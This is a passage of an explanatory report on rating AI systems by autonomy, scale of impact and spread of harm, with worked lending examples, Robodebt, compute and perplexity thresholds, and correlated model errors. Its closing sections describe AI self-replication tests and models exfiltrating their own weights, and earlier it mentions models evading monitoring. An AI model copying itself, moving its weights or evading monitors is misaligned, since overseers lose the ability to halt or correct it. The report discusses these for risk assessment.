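Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. The research suggested that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and judge the quality of predictions poorly. Green also argued that the oversight makes matters worse by making faulty algorithms look respectable and shifting blame to the front-line workers who approve their output. On this view, an agency should have to show, before adopting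 an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has since tested the assumption. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Making the AI fairer reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality.

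These professionals rejected fair and unfair advice equally often. Because they rejected almost half of it overall, a log of their decisions would still have looked like vigorous supervision. An override rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence that review works. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment measured bias rather than mistakes about who will repay, so a bank cannot use its 55% figure as an error-catching rate.

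People do sometimes catch an automated system's mistakes. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took control when their automated car was heading for danger and child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked.

Feedback may account for much of the difference. A driver sees the car drifting towards a barrier, but a loan officer who confirms a wrongful refusal never finds out, because the applicant gets no chance to repay. If so, lending, hiring and university admissions are close to the worst cases for human review.

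In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than new users do but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. The company therefore argues that laws should focus on whether people can monitor the system and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a rule, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for long tasks with many small steps. It applies less well to a loan refusal, which is a single step with nothing to interrupt.

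The most practical proposal, from Walter's (2023) policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, is to test human oversight and not rely on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

### Calculating the errors that remain

A short formula shows what such a test should measure:

remaining errors = cases × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × share of errors caught)

The loan system handles 300,000 cases a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 6,000. Officers review 8% of cases. If they catch half of the errors they see, the review corrects 240 wrongful refusals a year (6,000 × 0.08 × 0.5) and leaves 5,760 in place.

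| Cases reviewed | Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 240 | 5,760 |
| All | 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 10% | 600 | 5,400 |

Reviewing all 400,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, or the working year of roughly 40 people. If a bank assigned only ten officers, each would have two and a half minutes per application, and the catch rate would probably fall.

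The formula assumes that the reviewed cases contain their proportional share of the errors, as they would in a random sample. A bank can catch more errors by choosing which cases to review. Suppose it sends officers only the refusals just below the cut-off score, which make up 8% of cases but contain 40% of the wrongful refusals. If officers catch half of the wrongful refusals they review, they will correct 1,200 errors, twice as many as a full review with a 10% catch rate, with less than a tenth of the work.

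Reviewers also introduce errors, which the formula leaves out. In a full review, officers would see the 294,000 creditworthy applicants whom the system had correctly approved. If they wrongly refused 1% of these applicants, they would add 2,940 errors. With a 50% catch rate, the total would be 5,940, almost as many as with no review.

The catch rate is the number banks are least likely to have, but it is not hard to estimate. A bank can take 200 old applications from borrowers who did repay, attach a false recommendation to refuse to each, and mix them into the officers' normal work. If the officers approve only 20, the catch rate is 10%. The bank must remove the planted files before it sends any letters.

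### From the evidence to a rating

The four-point scale for autonomy is based mainly on approval, because assessors can check that property most easily. The other three properties help to decide borderline cases.

| Rating | What the system does | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs | Summarises an applicant's payment history for an officer |
| 2 | Proposes for approval | Recommends refusal, and an officer makes the decision |
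| 3 | Acts with partial review | Decides most cases, and officers review some in time to correct them |
| 4 | Acts without timely review | Decides every case, and auditors look at a sample a year later |

The difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 is how much the system influences decisions. If officers hardly ever depart from a system's score, the system is in effect proposing decisions and should be rated 2, even if the provider describes the score as information. The difference between 3 and 4 is whether people can intervene in time. An agent that can run in several modes should get the rating of the most autonomous mode its permissions allow, because someone will eventually use that mode.

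Choosing between an autonomy rating of 2 and 3 needs the most care, because many laws exempt systems that only assist a human decision, which gives providers a reason to want a 2. An assessor should give a 2 only if reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree with the system's output, and if they catch a good share of the errors planted in a test.

The loan system rates 3 for autonomy because officers review only 8% of its cases. If a credit officer had to approve every decision, the system would no longer be on Vietnam's high-risk list. But if the officers caught only 10% of the errors, wrongful refusals would fall by about 6%, from 5,760 to 5,400 a year, so the rating should stay at 3.

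## Measuring the scale of impact

Scale of impact, the second factor, covers several quantities, and the same system can look large by one and small by another.

| Quantity | What an assessor counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who operate the system or hold an account | Omits people on whom others use it |
| People affected | Everyone whose situation the output can change | Treats a late parcel and a lost home alike |
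| Decisions a year | Outputs that take effect | Ranks a spam filter above a parole tool |
| Geographic reach | Provinces or countries where the system runs | A rarely used app may cover a continent |
| Duration | How long the system runs, or a fault lasts | Nobody knows it at launch |
| Market share | Share of a service's customers who encounter the system | May be a large share of a tiny market |
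| Dependence on a critical service | People who would lose power, water, payments or care if the system failed | Ignores how quickly staff could take over |

The number of people affected in a year is probably the most useful single figure, and the other figures help to interpret it. If one of fifty competing lenders wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can try another, but if the only lender in a district does so, the applicant may get no credit at all. The total also grows the longer a fault lasts, so one that harms 6,000 people a year will have harmed about 18,000 if nobody notices it for three years.

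### Users and people affected

Providers tend to report the number of users because their software counts them automatically. This number measures impact reasonably well for a chatbot or a social network, where most of the harm reaches people through their own use. It is a poor measure for a loan system, whose users are bank staff rather than loan applicants. The number of business customers is an even poorer measure, since 10,000 customers might all be small shops or might include every large bank and hospital in the country.

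To count the people affected, an assessor can start with the system's decisions and identify whom each one affects. Someone who applies for three loans counts as one person, even though the system makes three decisions. It also helps to count relatives and employees separately from applicants, because the effect on them is less direct and their number is less certain.

A provider may not know how widely its model is used, especially if it gives the model away for others to run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, suggests collecting usage data from the companies that host models, which can track downloads, queries or users. Developers publish little about downstream impact. A 2024 index that scored 14 large developers for transparency gave them an average of 15% in this area, the lowest of any.

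### Harm concentrated in a small group

A total can look acceptable while one group bears most of the harm. Suppose that 20,000 of the loan system's 300,000 creditworthy applicants are market traders with irregular incomes, and that half of its 6,000 wrongful refusals fall on them:

| Group | Creditworthy applicants | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market traders | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
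| Everyone else | 280,000 | 3,000 | 1.1% |
| Total | 300,000 | 6,000 | 2% |

A trader is about 14 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly refused, but the overall figures would be the same if the errors were spread evenly. An assessor should therefore record the highest rate in any sizeable group next to the total. Rates in very small groups need caution because they can be high by chance. If the true rate is 2% for everyone, a group of 40 still has about a one-in-20 chance of three or more wrongful refusals, so a bank that compares dozens of such groups can expect to find a few with alarming rates.

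Some systems, such as a tool that ranks patients for organ transplants, harm few people but harm them severely. Their scale rating should be low, and the severity of the harm to each person should be assessed under human rights.

### Robodebt: automation and the number of cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can increase scale without advanced technology. From 2015 to 2019 the government checked the earnings welfare recipients had reported against their tax records, and demanded repayment where the two did not match. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records gave income for a longer period, often a full year, so the scheme averaged that income across the fortnights.

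Averaging is correct only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation therefore assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing, so they appeared to owe a debt.

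Officials had long known that averages were unreliable, but staff used to examine cases by hand and could manage only about 20,000 a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 automated interventions in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many. Even if the error rate had stayed at, say, 5%, mistakes would have risen from 1,000 to about 39,000. The error rate very likely rose too, because officers no longer asked employers for payslips. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

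The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "neither fair nor legal". According to the Commission's figures, officials had projected savings of about A$4.8 billion. The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

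### Numerical thresholds in law

Several laws quantify scale or something related to it, though most of the numbers apply to models, platforms or companies rather than AI systems.

| Law | Quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Operations used to train a general-purpose model | More than 10^25 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | At least 10,000 |
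| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly active users in the EU | At least 45 million |
| California, SB 53 | Training operations; developer's yearly revenue | More than 10^26; more than US$500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Training operations; developer's yearly revenue | More than 10^26; more than US$500 million |
| Vietnam, Decree 142 | Range of users, affected population, links to critical infrastructure | No number |

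A general-purpose AI model is one that can serve many different uses, such as a large language model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which brings it under the rules for systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

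The Digital Services Act comes closest to counting the people affected, although it covers online platforms and search engines rather than AI as such. Its threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes substantially.

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. In California, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and those with more than US$500 million in revenue have additional duties. Revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply. A few months before the state passed SB 53, the California working group advised against generic measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models, while a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI. Combining revenue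 with compute excludes the retailer, but it also exempts small firms with influential models from the additional duties. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training-cost threshold of US$100 million.

MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) describes scale of impact as the main criterion for classification in Vietnam's decree, but the law firms' summaries give no number for it. A few list entries and banking rules contain a figure. In other cases, a provider has to decide for itself whether affecting 50,000 people, for example, counts as a large impact.

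Scale is harder to measure because a Vietnamese provider must classify its system before launch, when the number of people affected is still a forecast. A low forecast also saves the provider money. The California working group warns that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not, as happened with an earlier AI law in New York. An assessor can ask for the sales plan behind the forecast and compare the forecast with the actual number after a year.

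### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just below the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it.

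Legislators chose compute largely for practical reasons. Developers can calculate it before training starts, using fairly well-established methods, and data centre operators may be able to check the result. User numbers and safety test results come much later. Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do, since prediction errors fall predictably as training compute grows. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), it also helps that only a few companies make the necessary chips.

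The relation weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, though it describes this method as "quite unreliable".

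| Yearly reduction (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute after three years for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model well below the EU's threshold could now match one that would have exceeded it three years ago. Growing budgets also push more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models exceeded 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that the research group Epoch AI had found. It projected 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while still missing exceptional models that are efficient enough to stay below it.

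Developers can also add capability after training by having a model produce many answers and choose the best, or reason at length before it replies. This takes inference compute, the computing needed each time someone uses the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly. The EU's threshold does not account for this, and neither did the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. A regulator would still have to choose the weights, and the developer may not know how much computing its customers will use.

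Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the first point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends using it to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether they are safe enough. The California working group and Ansari reach much the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that the EU's threshold creates only a presumption and is the most concrete of several routes to the systemic-risk rules.

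There is also some evidence that thresholds may become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help mainly at large scale: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, a developer with little computing power gains much less from such progress than the averages imply.

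The remaining defence of the compute threshold is that regulators can update it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise it, and the EU AI Act empowers the Commission to amend its threshold as technology improves. This defence depends on how quickly regulators act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

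Compute predicts the number of people affected even less well than it predicts capability. A laboratory can train an enormous model and show it to fifty researchers, whereas Robodebt used no training compute and reached hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their annual income over 26 fortnights. A recital of the EU AI Act allows thresholds to reflect the number of users a model may affect, which would bring them closer to measuring scale.

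### The debate over perplexity

In late 2026 the largest AI companies discussed a different metric. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

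For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The exponent, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the figure that developers usually plot.

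Perplexity has the advantage over compute of reflecting efficiency gains, because it measures the result of training rather than the resources used. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

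Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

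Kaplan also objected that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend. He suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

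Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates some of the progress that a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

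Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could easily manipulate a model's perplexity. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support a limit on perplexity because auditors would probably notice crude tricks and developers could improve the standard over time.

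Perplexity may become a useful measure of capability, but it does not measure impact. An unreleased model could have the lowest perplexity of any model and affect almost nobody outside the company that built it, so an assessor who is rating scale still has to count the people a system affects.

### Rating the loan system

The rating scale for this factor uses the number of people affected in a year. The bands are illustrative, like the rest of the scale.

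| Rating | People affected a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 to under 1 million |
| 3 | 1 million to under 10 million |
| 4 | 10 million or more |

The loan system makes or influences decisions about 400,000 applicants a year, so it rates 2. It wrongly refuses 6,000 of them, or 1.5%, before loan officers correct any errors. The bank should record the number of wrongful refusals alongside the rating, because systems with the same rating could wrong six people or 300,000.

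The result depends heavily on whom the assessor counts:

| People counted | Number a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused applicants | 6,000 | 1 |
| All applicants | 400,000 | 2 |
| Applicants and their households, at four people each | 1.6 million | 3 |

Counting all applicants is the most defensible choice. The bank can only estimate how many refusals are wrongful, and counting only those would mix scale with accuracy, so a provider could lower its scale rating by claiming that its system makes few mistakes. Household members are affected less directly than applicants.

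Moving the boundaries changes the rating just as easily. The upper limit of the band for a 2 is 100 times its lower limit. If the boundaries were 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million, the same loan system would rate 3. Under the original bands, Robodebt also rates only 2, since 433,000 people over a little more than four years is about 100,000 a year. Anyone who thinks that rating is too low has a reason to prefer narrower bands, or to give severity more weight when combining the factors.

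The size of the country also matters. Ten million people are about a tenth of Vietnam's population, and the EU's threshold of 45 million users is also about a tenth of its population. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, so a domestic system there could never reach a 4, and one that affected two-thirds of the population would still rate 2. Bands based on shares of the population would work better for a small country.

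Whoever sets the bands should do so before rating any system, since they might otherwise be tempted to move a boundary to favour a particular product. Providers may also be tempted to divide one product into regional versions so that each has fewer users. An assessor can prevent this by adding together all deployments that run the same system for the same purpose. For the loan system, that means including every branch and website through which the bank takes applications, and reviewing the rating if the total approaches one million.

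## Estimating how far harm can spread

The scale rating measures how many people a system affects now. The third factor, capacity to spread, covers how much that number can grow once something goes wrong. A hospital's triage program might affect only 3,000 patients a year, but if its supplier sends every update to 80 hospitals overnight, a faulty update reaches all of them by morning. A lottery operator's ticket checker might have ten million users but no way to pass an error to any other organisation.

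Harm can grow by four routes, and one fault may take several of them.

| Route | How the harm grows | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| One model in many products | Each product inherits the model's faults | Which products use the model, and how updates reach them |
| Correlated errors | Organisations with similar models fail the same people | How often their errors coincide on the same test cases |
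| Content that people pass on | Recipients forward a false or harmful output | How many new recipients each recipient adds |
| Systems that continue by themselves | Software keeps acting, or copies itself, without a new human decision | Permissions, and whether anyone can halt every copy |

### Systemic risk in law

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines the nearest legal term, "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning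 the companies that turn a model into products.

This definition covers only part of what an assessor needs. If every lender in a country bought the same simple credit-scoring formula, the formula's errors would spread widely, but it would pose no systemic risk as the Act defines it because it lacks high-impact capabilities.

The 10 October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), defined systemic risk almost as the EU does, but added harm to the environment and covered risks that either spread on a large scale in the value chain or have effects across borders. A draft dated four days earlier had nearly identical wording, but the final law has no such definition.

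The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, written by the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, explains that the chapter offers providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties on systemic risk. An appendix to the chapter lists characteristics that contribute to such a risk. Three of them bear directly on spread: the harm can develop faster than people can respond, set off a cascade of other harms, and be difficult or impossible to reverse.

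The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) doesn't quantify these characteristics, but its reporting deadlines give some idea of the speeds its drafters had in mind. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A death is worse than most breaches, so the deadlines seem to depend more on how quickly the harm could spread than on how bad it already is.

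### One model in many products

A developer can adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or quantising it (compressing it to run on cheaper hardware). Others can then adapt the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these chains of adaptation among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models.

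One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. Eighteen were adapted directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from two of those 18. If IBM had warned only the developers who adapted its model directly, it would have missed 88% of the descendants. In many other families, most models are adapted directly from the original, but a few lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

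Information about a model tends to get lost as others adapt it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation was, on average, about twice as long as its descendant's, and that roughly 30% of descendants had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the two models had different licences. The changes tended to be towards more permissive terms, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original licence. A small firm that builds a product on a fifth-generation model may therefore not know what the original developer warned against.

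Safety test results for one version of a model don't reliably carry over to models derived from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these derived models might fail the same tests, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates them before use.

These figures measure how far harm could spread, not actual harm. Some of the models may have no users, and fine-tuning can remove a fault as well as pass it on. But Laufer and colleagues could count only relationships that developers declared, so the real families are probably larger.

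The spread of harm is easier to control when a company keeps a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The company knows who its customers are and can correct a fault for all of them at once, but a faulty update can also reach them all. An assessor should therefore ask whether updates go to a small group of customers first. A company that sends each update to 5% of its customers and waits a week has a chance to notice a fault before the other 95% receive it.

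### Correlated errors

A creditworthy applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another, but this helps only if the second bank doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers call a market in which many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common concern that applicants could be locked out of such a market altogether.

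Suppose that an applicant tries three lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three refuse is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

If the three lenders' errors coincide completely, the probability that all three wrongly reject a creditworthy applicant is 0.02, 2,500 times higher than if the errors were independent. Even if only a few errors coincide, the number of people shut out rises steeply. The table applies the calculation to 300,000 creditworthy applicants who each try all three lenders.

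| Share of errors that coincide at all three lenders | Probability of three refusals | People shut out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000008 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 600 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| All | 0.02 | 6,000 |

Each lender's accuracy is the same in every row, so no audit of a single lender would detect the difference.

Measurements on real systems show that they fail on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. In one test of speech recognition, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When one company improved its system, it fixed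 disproportionately few of the errors that both competitors also made. These shared errors made up 27% of those it could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design.

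The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that changes supplier to avoid making the same errors as a competitor may therefore gain little, especially if both banks choose from the best models available.

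Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Part of the gap is reasonable, since any competent firm would turn down applicants who are a poor fit for the job.

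*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real hiring records of about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another job within 330 days, so a poor result can also count against them in later applications.

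Of the applicants who tried four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the algorithms. The algorithms rejected about 42% of applications on average, so roughly 3% would have received none if the decisions had been independent. Among those who tried ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Even so, an applicant would have had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

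To show that ordinary hiring does not work this way, they analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of universal rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, and that alone makes some people fail repeatedly.

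Systems that share a model do not always make the same errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained sets of models on shared or separate data, including German credit records, and found that sharing data generally made the models more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. In the image tests, failures overlapped less among systems built on a common base model than among systems trained from scratch, and the method of adapting the base model mattered considerably. An assessor who learns that three lenders use one model has good reason to test for overlap in their errors but does not yet know how large it is.

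The same paper offers a measure for such a test:

H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

H is 1 when errors are independent and higher when they coincide. It is about 4.9 in the speech test and would be 2,500 for three lenders whose errors coincided completely. H can be very large when error rates are low, so an assessor should also report the share of people whom every system fails. A lender cannot calculate either figure alone because it sees only its own refusals, but a central bank could ask several lenders to score the same set of anonymised applications.

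Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the concern about many firms using the same algorithm is overstated. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and 100 people apply, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though which ten may differ. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine.

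The argument is convincing where the number of places is fixed, as it often is in hiring, but much less so for lending. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people miss out under a shared algorithm if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, and many lenders do roughly that. A bank that wrongly refuses a good customer does not have to lend the money to somebody else, so the total number of loans can fall when lenders make the same errors.

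### Content that people pass on

A chatbot's false answer or a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, recording or video, can reach far more people than the system ever served. Suppose that an AI system produces a false notice that a bank is about to close, and 1,000 people receive it. Let R be the average number of new recipients that each recipient adds. If R is 0.8, the first 1,000 people pass the notice to 800 more, who pass it to 640, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is

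total cases = first cases ÷ (1 − R)

With R = 0.8 the total is 5,000, five times the original number.

| R | Total from 1,000 first cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit until new recipients run out or someone stops it |

Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. Cutting R from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the total, which is a good reason to use modest measures such as a visible label or a limit on forwarding.

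R doesn't measure how quickly harm spreads. In the example with R = 0.8, about 2,950 people have received the notice after three rounds of forwarding. The bank has three days to publish a denial and spare the other 2,050 if each round takes a day, but only half an hour if each round takes ten minutes.

An assessor can estimate R by following a sample of recipients and counting how many people each one sent the content to. The estimate will usually be too low, because private messages are hard to trace. Because R is an average, it may also hide a few people with huge audiences.

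The formula works for any harm that causes more of the same harm. Suppose lenders report refusals to a shared register and treat an earlier refusal as a warning sign. If each wrongful refusal leads to 0.8 more on average, the loan system's 6,000 wrongful refusals a year become 30,000 across all lenders.

### Systems that continue without new human decisions

The autonomy rating already covers how long a system runs unattended. To estimate spread, an assessor needs to know whether the system can increase the number of places where it acts, for instance by opening accounts or starting more agents. A program that sends the same payment reminder every month is highly automated but does not expand in this way.

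The extreme case is self-replication, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer and the copy can do the same. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that success rates on tests of the skills this would require had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled environments, and the institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that time. Models have improved considerably since then, so an assessor should treat these figures as a minimum.

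A model's success rate on separate tasks is higher than its chance of completing them all in sequence. If replication took five steps and a model managed each with a probability of 60%, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. But this chance climbs quickly as models improve, reaching 59% when the probability for each step is 90%.

The EU Code of Practice already covers part of this scenario. Companies must report certain breaches within five days, including those in which a model transfers its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of secure storage.

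A provider can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but it may not know about a copy on someone else's. As with forwarded messages, the number of copies grows if each one makes more than one further copy before anyone finds and removes it. An assessor should therefore compare how fast a system could copy itself with how fast the provider could find and stop the copies.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

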